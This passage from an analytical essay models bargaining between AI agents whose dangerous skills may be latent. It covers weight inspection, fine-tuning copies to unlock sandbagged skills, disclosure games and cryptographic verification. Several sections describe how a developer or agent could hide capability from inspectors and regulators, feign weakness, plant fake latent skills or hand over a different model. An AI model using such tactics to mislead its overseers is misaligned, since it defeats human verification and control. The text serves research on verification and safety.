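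The first step is sound, but it makes performance the better evidence only if the conflict is short compared with the time needed to restore the skill. Fine-tuning can reverse most of the effect of ordinary unlearning in minutes, and almost any party able to fight over a data centre could do this if it had suitable examples. If nearly everyone has the resources to do this, B gains little by learning that A has them too, and still needs to learn whether the skill is in A's weights.

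The weights also contain some information about the resources A's side would need. They determine how much training data and computing power it takes to restore a skill by a given method, and the number of weights gives a good idea of the hardware needed to run A. But B cannot learn from the weights whether A's side has these resources.

Performance is an imperfect guide to resources as well. A record of good results reflects only the resources A's side used, not any it kept in reserve. If A's developer has never tried to restore a suppressed skill, A's record doesn't show how quickly the developer could do so. B might learn more from the developer's staff, training data and GPU orders than from A's test results.

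Which argument is closer to the truth therefore depends on what share of agents with a hidden skill could use it in time and how accurately B can detect the skill.

### What inspection is worth to B

As an illustration rather than a published result, suppose that B will meet one agent from a large population. Every agent has an expressed chance of winning of 0.4, so B cannot tell them apart by their observed performance. Half of the agents have a latent skill that would raise this chance to 0.8. A fraction f of that half is prepared to restore the skill quickly and with few resources, and would expect 0.66 from a fight, as in the model of realizable strength. All the other agents would expect 0.30, including those that have the skill but could not restore it in time.

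B can offer 0.66, which every agent accepts, and keep 0.34. Or it can offer 0.30. It then keeps 0.70 if the agent accepts, but if the agent is prepared, there is a fight from which B expects only 0.12. Let r be the chance that B is facing an agent that has the skill and is prepared to restore it. The low offer gives B an expected result of

0.70(1 − r) + 0.12r = 0.70 − 0.58r.

This is better than 0.34 as long as r is below 0.36/0.58, or about 0.62. Before any inspection, r is f/2, which is at most 0.5, so B always makes the low offer, and a fight follows whenever the agent is prepared.

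Now suppose that B reads the weights perfectly and learns whether the agent has the skill, but nothing about the agent's resources. If the skill is absent, B safely offers 0.30. If it is present, r rises to f, and B makes the higher offer only if f is above 0.62.

| Share of agents with the skill that can restore it in time (f) | Chance of conflict without inspection | Chance of conflict with perfect reading | B's gain from perfect reading |
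|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 35% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 0 |

At f = 1, an agent's strength depends entirely on its weights, and reading them prevents every fight. At f = 0.5, an agent with the skill has only an even chance of being able to use it, so B still prefers to gamble even after a perfect reading.

At f = 0.7, reading prevents conflict, but B gains very little because it now offers 0.66 to every agent with the skill, including the 30% that would have accepted 0.30. Most of what B saves by avoiding fights goes to agents that could not have carried out a threat.

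Better information could also hurt B here. If inspectors routinely read weights, a developer could get a larger share for its agent just by leaving a dangerous skill in the weights. If this reward raised the proportion of agents with the skill from 50% to more than about 56%, and 70% of them were still prepared to restore it, B would do worse than if nobody could read weights.

If B's reading is no better than chance, its estimate of r does not change, and inspection does not help at any value of f. The Claude models performed at about chance on the WeightBench tasks that involve telling blocked skills from missing ones. A reader equally accurate about both kinds of agent would need to be right more than 62% of the time to affect B's offers at f = 1, and more than 89% at f = 0.7.

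False alarms matter too. Kabra and colleagues reported catching 94% of backdoors in tiny networks, with a 20% false-alarm rate. If B had a detector for latent skills with the same error rates, it would reduce the chance of conflict from 50% to 3% at f = 1. At f = 0.7, it would have no effect, because an alarm would raise r only to 0.58.

Evidence about resources can be just as useless by itself. Suppose preparation is equally common among agents with and without the skill, and B learns only that its agent is prepared. The agent still has no more than an even chance of having the skill, so B makes the low offer. But if B learned about both the weights and the resources, it could offer 0.66 to exactly the agents that would otherwise fight. At f = 0.5, where neither piece of information helps alone, having both would reduce the chance of conflict from 25% to zero and raise B's expected result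 from 0.555 to 0.61.

The result depends on the example's numbers. If 80% of the agents had the skill instead of half, learning that an agent was prepared would alone make B raise its offer, and learning that it was not prepared would let B safely offer 0.30. So B should first look for evidence about whichever condition is in more doubt, the skill or the means to use it.

### Fine-tuning a copy

If B can fine-tune a copy of A, it can train the copy on a few examples of hacking and see whether the score jumps, rather than having to find the skill by reading the weights. This worked on the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' contest, where studying the models without training them had worked poorly.

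B can also tell a blocked skill from a missing one the way Chen and colleagues did, by giving the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never learned the skill. Kabra and colleagues mention a backdoor detector that works on a related principle, attaching small sets of extra weights to a model, training them on suspicious examples, and analyzing how the training proceeds.

Small changes to the weights can also improve a model without ordinary training. Ahmed describes an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The same experiments show the advantage of running a copy. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users, but it could once it was able to see which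 parts of the text each model attended to.

However, success depends on who does the work. In four WeightBench tasks, the inspector must edit a language model's weights to stop its repetitive reasoning. Of the four models that attempted these tasks, only Claude Opus 5.5 (on three tasks) and Sonnet 5.5 (on one) scored above zero. A's developer may know how to do such a task even if B's inspector fails at it.

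Fine-tuning also lets B measure part of what it takes to turn A's latent capability into usable strength. B can record how many examples and training steps the copy needed, how long the work took on a given number of GPUs, and whether the copy lost other abilities. It can then test the restored copy against a replica of its own machines to estimate A's chance of winning more accurately than any general hacking test would allow. B may even estimate this better than A's side, which has to guess at B's defences.

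How much fine-tuning a copy helps B depends on why some agents can restore the skill and others cannot. In the example at f = 0.5, suppose all the agents have similar resources, but half of the latent skills return after 25 training steps and the rest would take months. By fine-tuning a copy, B could tell these cases apart and make the right offer every time, so the chance of conflict would fall from 25% to zero. If instead all the latent skills return equally quickly and the agents differ only in their resources, fine-tuning would reveal no more than a perfect reading of the weights, and the chance of conflict would stay at 25%.

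B's measurements could also be wrong in either direction. If A's side has a better method or a password, it will need less effort than B did, so B's effort is only an upper bound on the effort needed to restore that level of skill. If B has excellent examples that A's side lacks, A's side may need more effort or never reach the same level. Like A's side, B may be unable to write good enough examples of an exceptional skill.

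B would still not know whether A's side had collected its examples, had idle GPUs, or had the right to retrain the model it was using. The skill would return in B's copy after the same number of steps whether or not A's side was prepared to restore it.

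## Why an agent might reveal, hide or exaggerate latent capability

B can fine-tune a copy of A only if A's side provides one. A's developer largely decides what B gets to see, and that decision depends partly on how strong A is. B can therefore learn something about A's strength from A's willingness to be inspected, as well as from the inspection.

### When silence looks like weakness

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if a party can prove a favourable fact about itself, others will treat its silence as bad news. Economists call the result unraveling.

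Suppose that A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and that each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. This time, the two sides share equally what they save by not fighting, so A's share of the prize equals B's estimate of A's chance of winning. A fights if it expects to get more by fighting.

If no A offered proof, B would estimate A's chance at 0.6. A strong A would rather prove its strength and get 0.8. Once B expects this, it knows that a silent A is not strong and lowers its estimate to 0.5. A moderate A then does better by proving its strength and getting 0.6. Only a weak A gains nothing from proof, so B can tell that a silent A is weak. B therefore always learns A's strength, and they never fight.

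Being able to prove its strength can leave a party worse off on average. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker that can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. If the attacker cannot tell which defender it faces, its best choice is a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2. Now suppose an AI adviser knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker does not attack, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now knows that a defender whose adviser stays silent is weak, and it launches a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

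The defender would do better if it could commit the adviser to silence beforehand. The same reasoning applies if the defender holds the proof itself. A's developer might therefore prefer not to set up an inspection scheme before it knows what the inspectors would find.

### Why a strong A might not offer proof

In the opening case, B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a strong A expects 0.7 whether or not it proves its strength. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which the party receiving the information would use it to leave the other side with the least it would accept. Many outcomes are possible in such cases, and some are worse for the party with the information than having no evidence to show.

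A also cannot be sure that a better-informed B will offer better terms. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining games, Grok 4.7 made more balanced offers when each side knew the other's exact figure, but the final outcomes were much less balanced.

An agent may also choose not to prove its strength because the proof would use up more than the agent would gain from it. In the example with three levels of strength, a strong A gets 0.8 by proving its strength and can expect 0.7 from fighting, so proof is worth at most 0.1 to it. If the proof would use up 0.12, a strong A will fight instead.

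B may not know whether A can prove its strength. Suppose that half of all As cannot, whatever their strength. Every strong or moderate A that can prove its strength still does so, but B's estimate for a silent A is now 0.55 instead of 0.4. A weak A benefits from the higher estimate, while a strong A that cannot prove its strength fights. B is likely to face this uncertainty when capability is latent, because A's developer may never have tried to bring it out. A developer that tried and found nothing can also pretend that it never tried.

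Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat these two obstacles as one. Each party has a disclosure cost c, which it knows and others can only guess. The cost covers verification and the reactions of competitors and regulators, and it is infinite for a party that has no way to prove anything. If a party's true value is x, it discloses when x − c is at least P, the value that others assign to a silent party. P must in turn equal the average value of the parties that stay silent:

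P = E(x | x < P + c).

Disclosure costs don't always prevent unraveling. If the worst possible values are bad enough, others will think so badly of a silent party that even a costly proof is worthwhile. Disclosure also becomes more common as uncertainty about x grows, which suggests that a strong A has more reason to offer proof when its hidden skill could be large. When Bertomeu and colleagues tested their model on companies' earnings forecasts, they found that companies volunteered a good deal of bad news. Varying private costs could explain this, but a single fixed cost could not.

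Unraveling also requires each party to anticipate what the others will do. A moderately strong A has a reason to disclose its capability only if it expects a strong A to do so. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) notes that people in experiments often disclose less than the theory predicts, and that other researchers have attributed this to people's limited ability to reason about what others will do. Advanced AI systems could presumably follow the argument, but each would also have to expect its rival to follow it.

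### Inspectors who find a weak point

A strong A may refuse inspection because inspectors would learn more than its strength. Di Giovanni and Clifton give an example in which one country doesn't know whether another's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is the other country's weak point. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack on a guess. If the second country admits inspectors to show that its army is strong, they will also find the weak point.

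We can put A and B in these roles, using the numbers from the opening case. Suppose that B gains 0.05 and A loses 0.15 if a sneak attack succeeds, and that B loses 0.1 if the attack is mistaken. B thinks that A is probably not strong enough to justify the safe offer, so B offers 0.3 if there is no inspection.

| What a strong A does | What follows | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection | B offers 0.3 and they fight | 0.7 | 0.1 |
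| Admits inspectors unconditionally | B offers 0.7, A accepts, and B attacks the weak point | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Admits inspectors only if B first commits to a fair share and no sneak attack | A gets 0.8 and B keeps its word | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A does better by fighting than by allowing inspection unconditionally, so A and B fight even though A could have proved its strength. B also can't conclude from a refusal that A is weak.

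The problem would disappear if A could reveal its strength without revealing its weak point. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the same work, warns that this may be hard for a neural network. If the network has no cleanly separated parts, proving one fact about it may mean sharing all its weights, which could expose information a rival can exploit. With A's weights, B could privately test millions of inputs until it found some that made A malfunction, and then use them in a fight.

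Weights are also easy to copy, so an inspection could give B the skill that A wanted to prove it had. If B used that skill to repair its own defences, A's chance of winning might fall from 0.8 to 0.6. A could then expect only 0.5 from a fight, 0.2 less than before the inspection, and B could settle by offering A that much.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

The last row of the table depends on conditional disclosure, in which A reveals its information only if B has committed to how it will respond. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that agents able to disclose conditionally can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others punished it and told it nothing. (In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own plan.) These outcomes include every deal that both sides would prefer to a wasteful fight.

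Agents can carry out an agreed plan by each submitting a program that can read the others' programs. If all the programs follow the plan, every agent discloses its information and plays its part. If one agent's program departs from the plan, the others withhold their information from that agent and punish it.

The theorem assumes that agents cannot disclose anything false, that they can read each other's commitments, and that those commitments are binding. The agents must also start with the same beliefs about what kinds of agent they might face and share a trustworthy source of random numbers, but they do not need a mediator.

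Requiring programs to match exactly would rule out cooperation between agents built by different developers. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that judges other programs by what they do. Two such programs could check each other forever, so with a small probability ε, each cooperates without checking. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest possible payoff, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%.

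The theorem shows that a peaceful deal is available, but the agents may not choose it. In the example, a weak A would get 0.4 on the same terms, so B could expect 0.6 − 0.4q, where q is the chance that A is strong. If q is 0.6, B expects 0.36 from the deal, slightly more than the 0.34 it expects from gambling on a low offer. If q is below 0.5, B would rather gamble than commit to these terms, although it might prefer other terms to gambling.

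Di Giovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough to meet their assumptions. Clifton adds that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine one another this closely.

### Is the inspected copy the model that A runs?

Even a perfect inspection is of little use if A's side hands over the wrong model. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that A must somehow show that the code it shares governs its behaviour. They add that sharing the code may give away A's private information before B has revealed anything.

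One proposal is to put copies of both agents in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code, but can send out only what both agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send anything more, the box deletes everything inside it.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware that could let B's agent examine A's weights, report only A's strength, and then provably forget the rest. The agent would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The environment can produce a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside it. On recent NVIDIA chips, this protection slows a model by no more than 7%. However, researchers have broken into such environments by studying the timing of operations or patterns of memory use.

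The same hardware can help show which model was tested. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that an auditor test a model and issue a certificate tied to a digital fingerprint of its weights. The computer that later runs the model would recalculate the fingerprint, so a rival could check that the two fingerprints match without seeing the weights. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), methods of this kind are nearly worked out in theory for basic tests, but existing hardware may not be secure enough to use between hostile states.

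Other methods rely on mathematics instead of special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), one system generates each proof in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small random sample of the calculation, which gives a statistical assurance instead of a full proof. B could verify the output without A's help only if B already had the weights. *DiFR* (2025), for example, checks outputs against a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

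All of these methods can show B which model produced a result, but not whether A's side has another model. This matters much less if A wants to look strong, because A then needs to show only one strong model, and B has to check that A's side could actually use it in a fight. If A wants to look harmless, it has to prove that its side has no stronger model hidden. Patell and Guest think that proving this might require a country to let others track large amounts of its computing power. The monitoring methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not detect someone restoring a suppressed skill on one GPU.

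A's developer could at least make it risky to lie about which models it has. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes that a state with nuclear weapons first commit to a complete but encrypted declaration, then reveal it piece by piece as talks progress. A's developer could do the same with a list of its models. B could not tell at first whether the list was complete, but since the developer could no longer change it, any model B later found missing would prove that the developer had cheated.

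### Reasons to hide strength

In late November 1950, United Nations forces under American command launched an offensive in North Korea, believing they faced at most 70,000 Chinese troops. China had secretly moved in more than 300,000, and their counter-attack shattered the offensive. China had wanted to deter the advance, yet it did not let the Americans see its army. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) explains this by arguing that a strong party wants its opponent to think it is strong during talks, but weak if a fight begins.

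In Slantchev's model, A makes a demand and B accepts or refuses it. If B refuses, it can prepare more before the fight, but this is worthwhile only if A is strong. For an AI system, preparing might mean repairing the software that A would attack.

Suppose that a strong A wins 80% of the time against an unprepared B and 50% against a prepared one, while a weak A wins 40% and 35%. Preparing costs B 0.1, fighting costs each side 0.1, and B thinks that A is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it comes to a fight, B will prepare when it thinks the chance that A is strong is above

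(0.1 − 0.05) / (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.2.

If B prepares, a strong A's chance of winning falls by 0.3 and a weak A's by 0.05. With these numbers, Slantchev's formulas give an equilibrium in which a weak A always demands 0.58 and B accepts. A strong A demands 0.70 three quarters of the time and 0.58 otherwise. B refuses 40% of the demands for 0.70 and fights prepared. Because of that risk, a strong A expects 0.58 from either demand. When B receives the smaller demand, it still has to allow a 20% chance that A is strong.

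If a strong A would rather fight even a prepared B than settle on the modest terms, it pretends to be weak and makes the modest demand in the hope that B will refuse and fight unprepared.

A strong A feigns weakness less often when a surprise attack is more likely to succeed. If its chance of beating an unprepared B rises from 80% to 95%, it feigns weakness 14% of the time instead of 25%. B has more to fear from being caught unprepared, so it prepares on weaker suspicion, and A has to make its modest demand smaller to avoid alarming B. But if preparing lowers B's payoff by 0.15 instead of 0.1, a strong A feigns weakness two thirds of the time. A would therefore be most tempted to hide a hacking skill when the weaknesses it exploits are hard to repair.

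A may also hide a skill it has not yet restored, since B might attack to stop it from growing stronger. Patell and Guest argue that a powerful state can reassure its rivals more easily while they are unsure about both its abilities and its intentions. In the earlier example of secret restoration, B attacks if it sees more than a 50% chance that A will become strong and use its strength against B. Suppose B sees a 60% chance that A has the latent skill and a 60% chance that A would exploit it. The combined chance is 36%, so B waits. If A proves it has the skill, the chance rises to 60% and B attacks.

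A could try to prove its good intentions at the same time, but Patell and Guest warn that intentions can change. The people who control a powerful AI system may sincerely promise restraint, then leave office or change their minds once they have the power to break the promise.

A's developer might also stay quiet because regulators who learned that A had a dangerous hacking skill might restrict its use or order the developer to remove it. In the example with three levels of strength, a strong A gains only 0.1 by proving its strength, so a regulatory loss larger than that would keep it silent. The developer could show the proof to B in private, but B could then threaten to pass it on. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses why firms may say nothing when they don't know what their audience wants. A's developer may similarly not know whether proof of strength would make B concede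 more or attack.

### Reasons to exaggerate

A's side may instead want B to see more strength than A's side could use. It could plant a capability by arranging for inspectors to find a latent skill in A's weights that it lacks the means to restore. In the earlier model of realizable strength, a prepared A could expect 0.66 from a fight and an unprepared A 0.30. If B judged A by its weights alone, an unprepared A could gain 0.36 by looking prepared.

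A developer that can train a skill into a model and then suppress it can presumably also restore it. The bluff therefore suits a party that got its weights from someone else, such as a small company that downloaded a powerful public model but lacks the examples and experts to unlock it. It also suits a developer that has lost its data, staff or access to GPUs. A developer could also train A to break into the kind of replica that inspectors use, even though A would fail against B's real machines.

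If too many agents try this bluff, it stops working. In the earlier population example, B offers 0.66 to an agent with a latent skill only if more than about 62% of such agents are prepared to restore it. If 90 out of 100 are prepared, about 45 more agents could plant the skill as a bluff before B stopped making that offer. B would then go back to offering 0.30 and end up fighting every prepared agent it met, so agents that were telling the truth would lose the better offer too.

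Looking strong can also provoke attack or regulation. A strong A might hide its capability to avoid these, and a bluffing A would be less able to cope with them. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* quotes the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's warning that troops sent to create an illusion may achieve nothing and be missing when their commander needs them. Similarly, if A's side uses its computing power on an impressive display, it will have less left for a fight.

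### Evidence that is hard to fake

Spending alone won't convince B that A is prepared. Suppose again that the two sides split the savings from peace equally. A prepared A gets 0.77 if B believes it is prepared, and expects 0.66 from fighting if B does not, so being believed is worth 0.11 to it. An unprepared A gets 0.40 if B knows it is unprepared and 0.77 if it fools B, so it would spend up to 0.37 on the deception. B needs evidence that a prepared A can produce easily but an unprepared A would find very hard or impossible to produce.

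Reserved computing power is useful evidence only when restoring the skill takes a lot of computation, such as reinforcement learning against many copies of a realistic target. A's side might rent the machines just for the day of the inspection, so B should check them repeatedly and without warning. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, keeping 1,000 idle costs about $17.5 million a year. A party that expects to fight has more reason to pay this, because the reserve would be useful in a fight.

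Good training examples are harder to fake, since A's side can't produce them without expertise. But if B sees them, it may learn which of its own weaknesses to repair. A's side could commit to the collection in encrypted form and let B choose a few examples at random to inspect. If half the collection were worthless, the chance that 20 random examples would all be good is about one in a million. B would still learn something from those 20, unless its inspector examined them in a secure environment and then forgot them.

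The most direct evidence is a timed demonstration, in which A's side restores a suppressed skill while B times it. This tests the data, the computing power and the experts together. B should choose the date, so that A's side has no time to borrow what it lacks, and should make sure that nobody has already restored the skill. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a suitable check for the training run, in which the developer records intermediate results during training and the other party recalculates a selection of them on secure hardware. B could use a fingerprint of the suppressed weights to confirm that the training began from them.

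The GPU time may cost very little, but restoring the hacking skill in front of B would also warn B to prepare. With the numbers used for feigned weakness, this warning would reduce what a strong A expects to get by fighting from 0.7 to 0.4. A's side could instead restore a harmless skill that it had suppressed in the same way, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle. B would then learn how quickly A's side can work, but not whether it has good examples of hacking. This may still carry some risk, because in the experiments with password-locked models, training on one locked skill sometimes unlocked another.
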